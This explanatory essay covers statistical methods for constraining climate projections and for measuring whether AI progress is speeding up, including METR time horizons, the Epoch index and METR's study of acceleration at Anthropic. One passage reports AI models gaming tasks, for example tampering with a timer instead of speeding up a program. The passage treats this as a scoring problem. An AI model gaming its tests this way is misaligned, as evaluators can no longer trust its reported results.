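Suppose the line is $z = 2 + 1.5x$, the models scatter around it by 2, and the measurement of $x$ is 10 ± 2. The constrained projection is then 17 ± 3.6. If a rival record gives $x$ as 6 ± 2, the constrained projection is 11 ± 3.6.

A climate model produces thousands of quantities, and some will correlate with the future change by chance. These chance correlations are harder to rule out when models share code. With 30 independent models, a correlation has to exceed 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 10 it has to exceed 0.63. If 30 related models contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, a correlation of 0.5 seems significant at that level but isn't. Knutti and colleagues also warn that a constraint may look too strong if all the models have similar structural faults.

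A physical explanation offers some protection, and so does testing the relation in a new generation of models, which nobody could have searched when the relation was found. Not every relation survives such a test intact. One example is the temperature proxy for the Atlantic circulation, although it links two features of the past, whereas an emergent constraint links the present to the future. Its makers, who included the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, tested it in 15 older models, and it worked very well in all but two, according to a 2025 post by Rahmstorf on RealClimate. Jens Terhaar and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found a larger uncertainty, although the proxy still worked in simulations of the future with a clear decline in the circulation.

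Rahmstorf replies that the newer models are unsuitable for this test. In 23 of 24 of them, the ocean south of Greenland cools less than it actually did, and many respond too strongly to aerosols. He may be right, but if researchers can choose a generation of models because a relation holds in it, a new generation no longer tests that relation.

In 2021 the IPCC found no robust evidence for constraining projections of the Atlantic circulation. The later estimate of a 51 ± 8% weakening relies on relationships across current models. The next generation of models will test those relationships better than further calculation could.

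### Updating the whole ensemble

Ribes and colleagues apply the Bayesian update from the start of this section to a whole curve of temperatures. They proceed in three steps:

1. **Build the prior.** They estimate the forced temperature curve of each of 22 models for every year from 1850 to 2100. The average curve is the best guess before any measurement, and the differences between models give its uncertainty.
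2. **Describe the measurements.** They write the record from 1850 to 2019 as $y = Hx + \varepsilon$. Here $x$ is the real forced curve, $H$ picks out the years with measurements, and $\varepsilon$ contains measurement error and internal variability, including fluctuations that last for many years.
3. **Update.** They calculate which forced curves remain plausible given the record, including the part of each curve that lies in the future.

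The future part changes because past and future are correlated across the models. With one number for each period, the calculation fits on a page. Suppose the models give 1.2 ± 0.3°C of past warming and 3.2 ± 0.7°C of warming by 2100, with a correlation $r$ between the two, and the measured past warming is 1.1 ± 0.1°C. The corrected future warming is

$$3.2 + \frac{r \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3^2 + 0.1^2}\,(1.1 - 1.2)$$

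With $r = 0.8$ this is 3.0 ± 0.5°C. With $r = 0.4$ it is 3.1 ± 0.6°C, and with no correlation it stays at 3.2 ± 0.7°C, however good the measurement is. In this simple form, the update is also an emergent constraint in which past warming is the measurable quantity.

The full calculation narrowed Ribes and colleagues' range for warming by 2100, relative to 1850–1900, from 3.2 ± 1.2°C to 3.0 ± 0.7°C in a middle scenario and from 5.4 ± 1.9°C to 4.9 ± 1.1°C in the highest-emissions scenario. The uncertainty fell by about half for the end of the century and by about two thirds for the years before 2040. The calculation raised the lower end of the range and lowered the upper end, whereas earlier methods had mostly lowered the upper end.

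The length of the record helps explain this. An earlier study estimated how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide doubled, if it rose by 1% a year. Using only the warming from 1981 to 2014, that study obtained a range of 0.90 to 2.27°C. Ribes and colleagues, whose record began earlier, obtained 1.33 to 2.36°C. They suspect that the warming before 1981 rules out the lowest values, because in each of their models the warming at doubling is at least as large as the warming the model had already reached by 2020.

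The weak point is the prior, because the 22 models behind it have the same weaknesses as other climate ensembles and cover little of the uncertainty in past aerosol emissions. When Ribes and colleagues started from the older generation of models instead, the corrected curves for the past were almost identical, but the projected warming in 2100 differed by 0.3 to 0.5°C, partly because the two sets of scenarios differ.

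Li, Zwiers and Zhang (2025) argue in *Should we think of observationally constrained multidecade climate projections as predictions?* that projections constrained by the entire temperature record are now good enough to count as predictions. They report that simpler methods and shorter records constrain projections less well. Their case is strong for how the climate responds, but they calculate a separate result for each emissions scenario, so these are not yet forecasts.

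### When the records disagree

All four methods take a measurement as given, but for the Atlantic circulation researchers have to choose between several. Rahmstorf describes how Terhaar and colleagues reconstructed the circulation's history from the heat that the ocean loses to the air. Nobody measures this heat loss directly over the whole ocean, so they took it from two reanalyses, which are weather models fed with past observations. The European reanalysis gave a minimum in the 1980s and a maximum in the early 2000s, as other reconstructions do. The Japanese one gave a history that, in Rahmstorf's view, resembles none of the others. Rahmstorf has a stake in the dispute because he helped develop the rival temperature proxy, but the same method did produce two different results.

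Some of the disagreement arises because the records cover different periods. Over the years that the two teams' reconstructions share, the temperature proxy shows no significant trend either. It shows a long-term decline because it extends back to 1900 and indicates a stronger, stable circulation until about 1960.

Researchers can handle rival records in three ways. Suppose the projection is again 30 ± 10%, record A implies a weakening of 10%, and record B implies 40%, each with a claimed error of 5 percentage points.

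**The most transparent option is to run each record separately.** Record A gives 14 ± 4.5% and record B gives 38 ± 4.5%. Comparing the results shows immediately whether the dispute matters. It does here because they are far apart, and a planner who sees only one of them will be overconfident.

The records differ by 30 points, so their claimed errors of 5 points can't both be right, and the correction needs to include structural error. If the records' faults are independent, the gap implies an error of about 21 points for each record and 15 for their average. The combined measurement is then 25 ± 15%, and the corrected projection is 28 ± 8%, only slightly narrower than the range from the models alone. But two records are very few for estimating an error, and if they share a fault, even 15 points is too small. Ribes and colleagues had an easier task with global temperature because the dataset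 they used comes in many equally plausible versions, each with different corrections, and the other main datasets mostly fell within its range.

Someone who considers A and B equally credible can average over the records by giving each of the two separate results a probability of one half. The average is 26%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The combined distribution is wider than the projection was before any measurement, as it should be if one record is right and the other wrong. The average is a poor summary because almost all of the probability lies near 14% or near 38%.

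A strict Bayesian would also weight each record by how well it fits the prior. Record B is closer to the models' 30%, so its probability rises from 50% to 77%, and the average moves to 32%. This is legitimate if the models deserve trust. But because the weighting already relies on the models, their agreement with record B can't then be cited as evidence for them.

Adding structural error makes sense when every record is partly wrong, while averaging over the records makes sense when one of them is probably right. In both cases, the forecast should show the result from each record alongside the combined result.

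Researchers also have to convert a record into the quantity the models project. The gaps in coverage and the water temperatures mentioned earlier had lowered estimates of past warming by about 15%. Ribes and colleagues chose a dataset without gaps and multiplied it by 1.06 to correct for the water temperatures. Skipping this step would have lowered their projection without justification.

### Testing a method with a model in place of reality

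Researchers cannot yet check projections for 2100 against observations, so they test a constraint on models. As in the experiment described earlier, they treat each model in turn as the real world and use the constraint to predict its future from its simulated past and the other models. If the method produces 90% ranges, about 90% of them should contain the value the model simulated.

Ribes and colleagues did this with 66 simulations of the highest-emissions scenario, and their ranges contained the answer in 86% of cases. One Canadian model, which warms unusually fast, supplied 25 of the 66 simulations. When they gave each model equal weight, the figure rose to 91%.

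Knutti and colleagues used the same test to set $\sigma_D$, which determines how strongly their method down-weights models with poor skill. A small value made the best estimates more accurate but the ranges too narrow. About 0.37 was the smallest value at which the ranges still contained the answer 90% of the time. But the test was too easy because some models were near-copies of each other and so predicted each other very well. With only one model per institution, the smallest acceptable value was 0.57, and the ranges for the future became about 20% wider.

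The test can expose a method that is overconfident or that fits natural fluctuations, but it can't expose an error that all the models share. The caretaker who set thirty clocks by a slow watch could hide one of them and predict its time from the other 29 to within a minute, even though all thirty were four minutes slow.

A backtest against real data, such as using measurements up to 1990 to constrain a projection for 2020, would be more convincing. Knutti and colleagues explain that this rarely works for the climate because the early data are short and poor, and thirty years is often too little for the forced change to stand out. They add that modellers already knew the later data when they built their models, and that there is only one real outcome to score against. Passing the test with stand-in models is therefore necessary, but it is weaker evidence than a forecaster would like.

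### How the IPCC treated models that warmed too fast

Some of the climate models behind the IPCC's 2021 report were so sensitive to carbon dioxide that they did not reproduce past warming well. Researchers call them "hot models". If the IPCC had weighted all models equally, as it had before, these models would have raised the projected warming even though they conflict with the temperature record.

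The authors instead produced what they call assessed warming. It was the first time that an IPCC report explicitly built its temperature projections from model scenarios, measurements of past warming and separate evidence on climate sensitivity. They worked as follows:

1. They took three published constraints on the new models: the weights of Liang and colleagues, the Bayesian update of Ribes and colleagues, and an emergent constraint based on recent warming. They averaged the lower ends, the middle values and the upper ends separately.
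2. They ran an emulator, a very simple climate model that imitates the complex ones. They set its sensitivity from several lines of evidence, including ancient climates and the physics of clouds. The best estimate was 3°C of eventual warming for doubled carbon dioxide, with a range of 2 to 5°C.
3. They averaged the two results, with half the weight on each.

The next table compares the raw and the assessed warming for 2081–2100, relative to 1995–2014:

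| Emissions scenario | Raw models (°C) | Assessed (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.7 (0.2–1.5) | 0.6 (0.2–1.0) |
| Low | 1.2 (0.6–2.0) | 0.9 (0.5–1.5) |
| Middle | 2.0 (1.4–3.0) | 1.8 (1.2–2.6) |
| High | 3.1 (2.2–4.7) | 2.8 (2.0–3.7) |
| Highest | 4.0 (2.7–5.7) | 3.5 (2.4–4.8) |

The upper ends fell by 0.4 to 1.0°C and the lower ends by at most 0.3°C. The stated likelihood also rose from "likely", the default for a raw range, to "very likely".

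Averaging the ranges was cautious. Multiplying the results together as if they were independent would have counted some evidence more than once, because the three constraints use overlapping sets of models and largely the same measured warming, which is also part of the evidence on climate sensitivity.

The IPCC judged warming as fast as the hot models project to be very unlikely but not impossible, and still used those models to describe what such warming would look like.

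They applied the correction only to global temperature and to quantities that rise or fall with it, such as Arctic sea ice in September and many weather extremes. They relied on the uncorrected models and their own judgement to project the Atlantic circulation, which is not one of these quantities.

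## Is AI progress speeding up, and why do the measures disagree?

AI capability has no standard unit, so researchers build one out of tests, and much of the dispute over whether AI progress is speeding up comes from how they build it. Climate scientists who correct a projection with a disputed record at least agree on the unit, since a degree of warming meant the same in 1900 as it does now.

Acceleration is also harder to measure than a trend because it is the difference between two trends. Suppose researchers cut a record in half and compare the slopes of the two halves. Each half has half as many readings, which makes the error of its slope 2.8 times as large, by the formula in the bathroom scale example. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by a further 1.4, so the change in slope is about four times as uncertain as a single slope through the whole record. A record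 can therefore be long enough to show clearly that AI is improving but too short to show whether it is improving faster.

Whether progress appears to be speeding up also depends on the scale. If the tasks an AI system can do grow from one hour to two, four, and then eight over equal intervals, the gain in hours keeps increasing but the doubling time stays the same. AI researchers usually treat steady doubling as a constant pace, and speak of acceleration only when the doubling time shrinks.

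### How long a task an AI system can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes how METR computes it:

1. Human experts work through a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR estimates how the model's chance of success depends on the human time.
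3. METR reads off the task length at which this chance is 50%.

No single test is both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for a model that writes complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set contained 66 small steps of software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR puts all the tasks on one scale by using the time they take people.

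METR fits the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time with a logistic curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7, the curve gives these chances:

| Human time | Chance of success |
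|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap can be much larger. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first figure was a record, but the second was about the same as for older models, so the model looked like a large advance at 50% reliability and little progress at 80%.

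The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint is about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all, and that it covers only software. This is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of task one can safely hand over. It is a weaker argument about the pace of progress, because the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate over the years. Witkin concedes this in *Against the METR graph*, although he thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph.

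Witkin objects to the tasks and to the people who set the human times. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that needs judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR itself lists these differences. Witkin adds that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

How much this affects the trend depends on the kind of error. If METR's experts took twice as long on every task as the right experts would have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. If they were slow only on the long tasks, perhaps because those required knowledge of an unfamiliar program, the horizons of the newest models would be too long and progress would seem to speed up.

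### What moves the trend

METR's January 2026 update of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 multiplies a year's growth by almost five, without any new measurements. Doubling times are shorter for later periods, as one would expect if progress had sped up. But each later start also leaves fewer models to fit, and a forecaster who chooses the start after looking at the graph can make a change in the trend look sharper than it is, as critics of climate models did by starting from 1998.

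*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Once that share is sizeable, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than the total. On this account, the trend since 2024 includes a temporary boost, much as El Niño raised the warming trend of the 2010s for a time.

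The newest models strongly affect estimates of any recent trend, and they are the hardest to measure. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is eleven months of progress at the fast doubling time of 89 days and two years at the slow one of 196 days. David Rein of METR warned readers to take "extremely noisy" literally. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

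The noise comes from a shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the set. Suppose there are only five tasks of about 16 hours, and that the success rate falls with task length as gradually as the two figures for Opus 4.5 imply. If these tasks alone determined the result, a model that completed two would have a horizon of 8 hours and one that completed three would have a horizon of 32 hours, so a single lucky run would quadruple the estimate. In practice the shorter tasks make the estimate more stable, but they do little to set an upper limit.

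By May 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, had reached the limit of what the task set could measure, and some forecasters worried that it had "broken" the graph. Marcus replies that the graph still has plenty of room if models must succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that a stricter standard keeps the existing tasks useful for longer, but it doesn't add the long tasks that the set lacks.

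Scorers must also decide how to treat cheating. If a task is to make a program run faster and the model tampers with the timer instead, the scorer can count the run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. More runs would reduce noise, but they would not settle what the test should count.

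### One score from many benchmarks

The research institute Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The index does not use data on how long tasks take people.

Suppose Anna scored 90% on an easy exam and Ben scored 50% on a hard one. Their scores alone don't show who is better. But Cara took both exams and scored 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Her scores show how much harder the second exam is, and they suggest that Ben is somewhat better than Anna. With enough students who took more than one exam, an examiner can put all the students and all the exams on one scale.

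Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for AI with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. For Anna, Ben and Cara, with $\alpha$ set to 1 and the easy exam at zero, the hard exam comes out at 2.8, Ben also at 2.8, Anna at 2.2 and Cara at 1.4.

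Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the tests. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers fixed both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. These choices don't affect comparisons of pace, such as whether one period's growth is twice another's. Those comparisons do depend on the S-shaped curve, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

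The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula contains no dates, so nothing in it forced the line to be straight. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts METR's time horizon fairly well:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

This gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, whose capability was 1.60, and about 180 minutes for GPT-5, whose capability was 2.65. Lee quotes METR's own estimates as 4 minutes and 3 hours. The close match is unsurprising, because Ho and colleagues fitted the relation to METR's data. The relation is still useful for translating between the measures. If capability grows linearly, the horizon doubles at a steady rate, about every four months at 0.55 units a year. If capability grew twice as fast, the horizon would double in half the time.

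One number can't describe every ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed partly the reverse pattern. If companies concentrate on programming while programming tests become a larger share of the benchmarks, the index can rise faster than AI ability in general. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have done well on them yet. Later results can therefore revise the top of the scale, where an acceleration would appear.

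In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. The curves included a straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that bend steadily upwards. Epoch chose the number of breaks using a criterion that penalises complexity, because adding breaks never makes the fit worse. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. The main cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

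A single jump is easy to mistake for a lasting change of pace. If a score normally rises by 10 points a year but jumps by a further 5 in June, it gains 15 points from one January to the next, and the pace seems to have risen by half. Forecasters need the following year's scores to tell whether it has. Sceptics can also raise this possibility for Mythos. Marcus cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos is not far from the earlier ECI trend, although its time horizon caused much alarm.

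### An audit of the public evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that this required strong extra assumptions. He audited the data instead, using 62 selected AI systems and evidence available up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasts connect capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 of the systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only 7 had both. All 35 systems with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had compute estimates, and none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The public record is therefore not enough to determine whether a given amount of compute now yields more capability than it used to, which is one form an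 acceleration could take.

Costa also compared the old and new versions of METR's time horizon, using seven systems that had results on both. He fitted a line through the logarithms of the two results and got a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a model that gains one doubling on the old version gains about 1.2 on the new one. A horizon that doubled every 120 days on the old version would double every 100 days on the new one, with no change in the models. The new version stretches the scale instead of shifting every result by the same amount, so the trend changes even if researchers convert all the old results.

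With only seven systems, the size of the stretch is very uncertain, and the interval only narrowly excludes no stretch. Costa estimates that detecting a stretch of 10% would take 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions. The result also depends on the scale used to compare scores. When he compared MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the harder MMLU-Pro across six systems, the slope was 0.98 using the logarithms of the odds of a correct answer and 1.98 using the logarithms of the scores.

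The audit also draws on few sources. Of its 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme, a concentration that Costa calculates is equivalent to having 1.85 equally represented sources. Like climate models with a shared component, these 52 measurements share tasks, scoring and statistical choices, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa does not blame METR for this, and credits its documentation for making the audit possible.

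His figures come from a single-author preprint and cover only the systems he selected, so another selection would give different percentages. They show how little independent evidence there is for any claim about the pace of progress, including the claim that it is steady.

### Revenue, cost and other yardsticks

Some measures avoid benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, without Gemini. It grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. This looks like a clear acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by 10 times, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Two invented companies show the effect:

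| Year | Company A (triples) | Company B (grows tenfold) | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7 times |

The total accelerates every year, although neither company does. The same can happen to a graph of the best available AI models when a company that improves faster takes the lead. Todd's question is whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total. If it can, AI revenue as a whole will have moved to a faster trend.

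METR has proposed a more direct measure of AI research, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively.

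These results are modest, but the agents worked alone and started from a version that people had already improved about 77 times. We can learn little from the trial about how much faster a researcher works with an AI assistant.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and suggested that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. It comes from the first stage of training, so it would miss any speed-up in later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside companies point to slower growth than the benchmarks do.

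### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from inside one company, so a changing mix of companies can't explain it. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all AI development inside the company. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

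In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the chance of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The company kept its rating of the risk at "low". A security blogger wrote in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company was noticeably less sure of that rating, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

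Anthropic published that assessment on 14 August, two days after METR began studying internal data and interviewing staff at the company, at Anthropic's invitation. METR's researchers finished this work on 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

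Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. This wider range is better to use in a forecast than a statistical interval, which covers the scatter of the scores around the trend but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

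Three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, made a large difference. They finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a pattern of one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models don't fit it. Including the newer models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, to about 1.9.

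This kind of evidence can distinguish a jump from a change of slope, since the scores kept climbing steeply after the jump. But a few points at the end of a short record strongly affect the slope. The comparison also needs consistent dates. If older models were dated by release and newer ones by the end of training, which comes earlier, the line would bend upwards for that reason alone.

METR also says that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the normal pace was a quarter higher than the one METR used for comparison, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.5. But METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

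### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025, and steady growth in compute would not explain why progress sped up. Rodriguez reports that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these may have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

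Much of the public evidence for AI's contribution comes from the people who use it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes an earlier METR trial, by Joel Becker and colleagues, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks, with AI allowed on a random subset. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial used models from early 2025, so it doesn't measure how useful AI is now, but it shows that people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

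Even if the factor of 12 is accurate, a company could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose a cook spends half an hour chopping vegetables and half an hour baking them. Chopping twelve times as fast cuts the total from 60 minutes to 32.5, a speed-up of about 1.8, because the baking takes as long as before. AI researchers similarly have to wait for the computer time that their experiments need.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that some of his colleagues disagree, starts from code instead of opinions. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa concludes, coding agents alone have more than doubled the average researcher's output. One simple version shows how such a calculation works. Let research output be

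$$\text{output} = \text{code}^{a} \times \text{other work}^{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the importance of code. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of $8^a$. That is 2 if $a$ is one third and 2.8 if it is one half. Everything rests on the assumption, which Kwa states, that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold, and with $a$ at one half the gain falls from 2.8 to 2.

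Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved Claude doing large pieces under close direction. This agrees with employees' statements to METR that progress came mainly from AI assistance and not yet from fully autonomous contributions. But these shares don't measure speed, since a task that Claude leads may take as long as before.

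Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the findings and of Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it did not believe it had reached that point.

The measures may disagree partly because they compare different things. METR's factor of two compares the present pace with the past one, while Anthropic's August statement compared the present pace with what it would be without AI. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI makes research 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. With METR's lowest and highest factors, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1. The true figures should be somewhat higher, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. A threshold of two lies within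 METR's range by either comparison, so it has plausibly, but not certainly, been crossed.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence even when they could see all of it.

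In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy.

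The redactions matter most for forecasting future progress. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR should be more confident.

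There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers were not simply confirming what they already believed. METR also disclosed that its staff disagreed about parts of the result.

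Still, the organisation that supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit also made the most important assessment of acceleration inside a company. Anthropic's promised analysis would add detail but little independent evidence, because it would use the same models and internal scores. A similar study at OpenAI or Google, by different researchers using a different index, would better test whether the speed-up extends beyond one company and one way of measuring it.

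## Do benchmark trends overstate what AI does in real work?

Benchmarks overstate how long a task an AI agent can reliably finish in ordinary work. It is harder to tell whether they also overstate the pace of progress, because AI companies have only just begun to publish results on real tasks. When METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, they wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear".

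### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of November 2026. It gives the real-task success rate of the company's coding agents, which is the share of delegated research tasks that they finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

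Success varied widely with the kind of work. The next table adds two figures from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), to three from OpenAI's summary:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
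| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes the method. An AI agent classified the recorded sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by an estimate of how long a human would have taken, without timing people on these tasks. It dropped sessions with an uncertain outcome and any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

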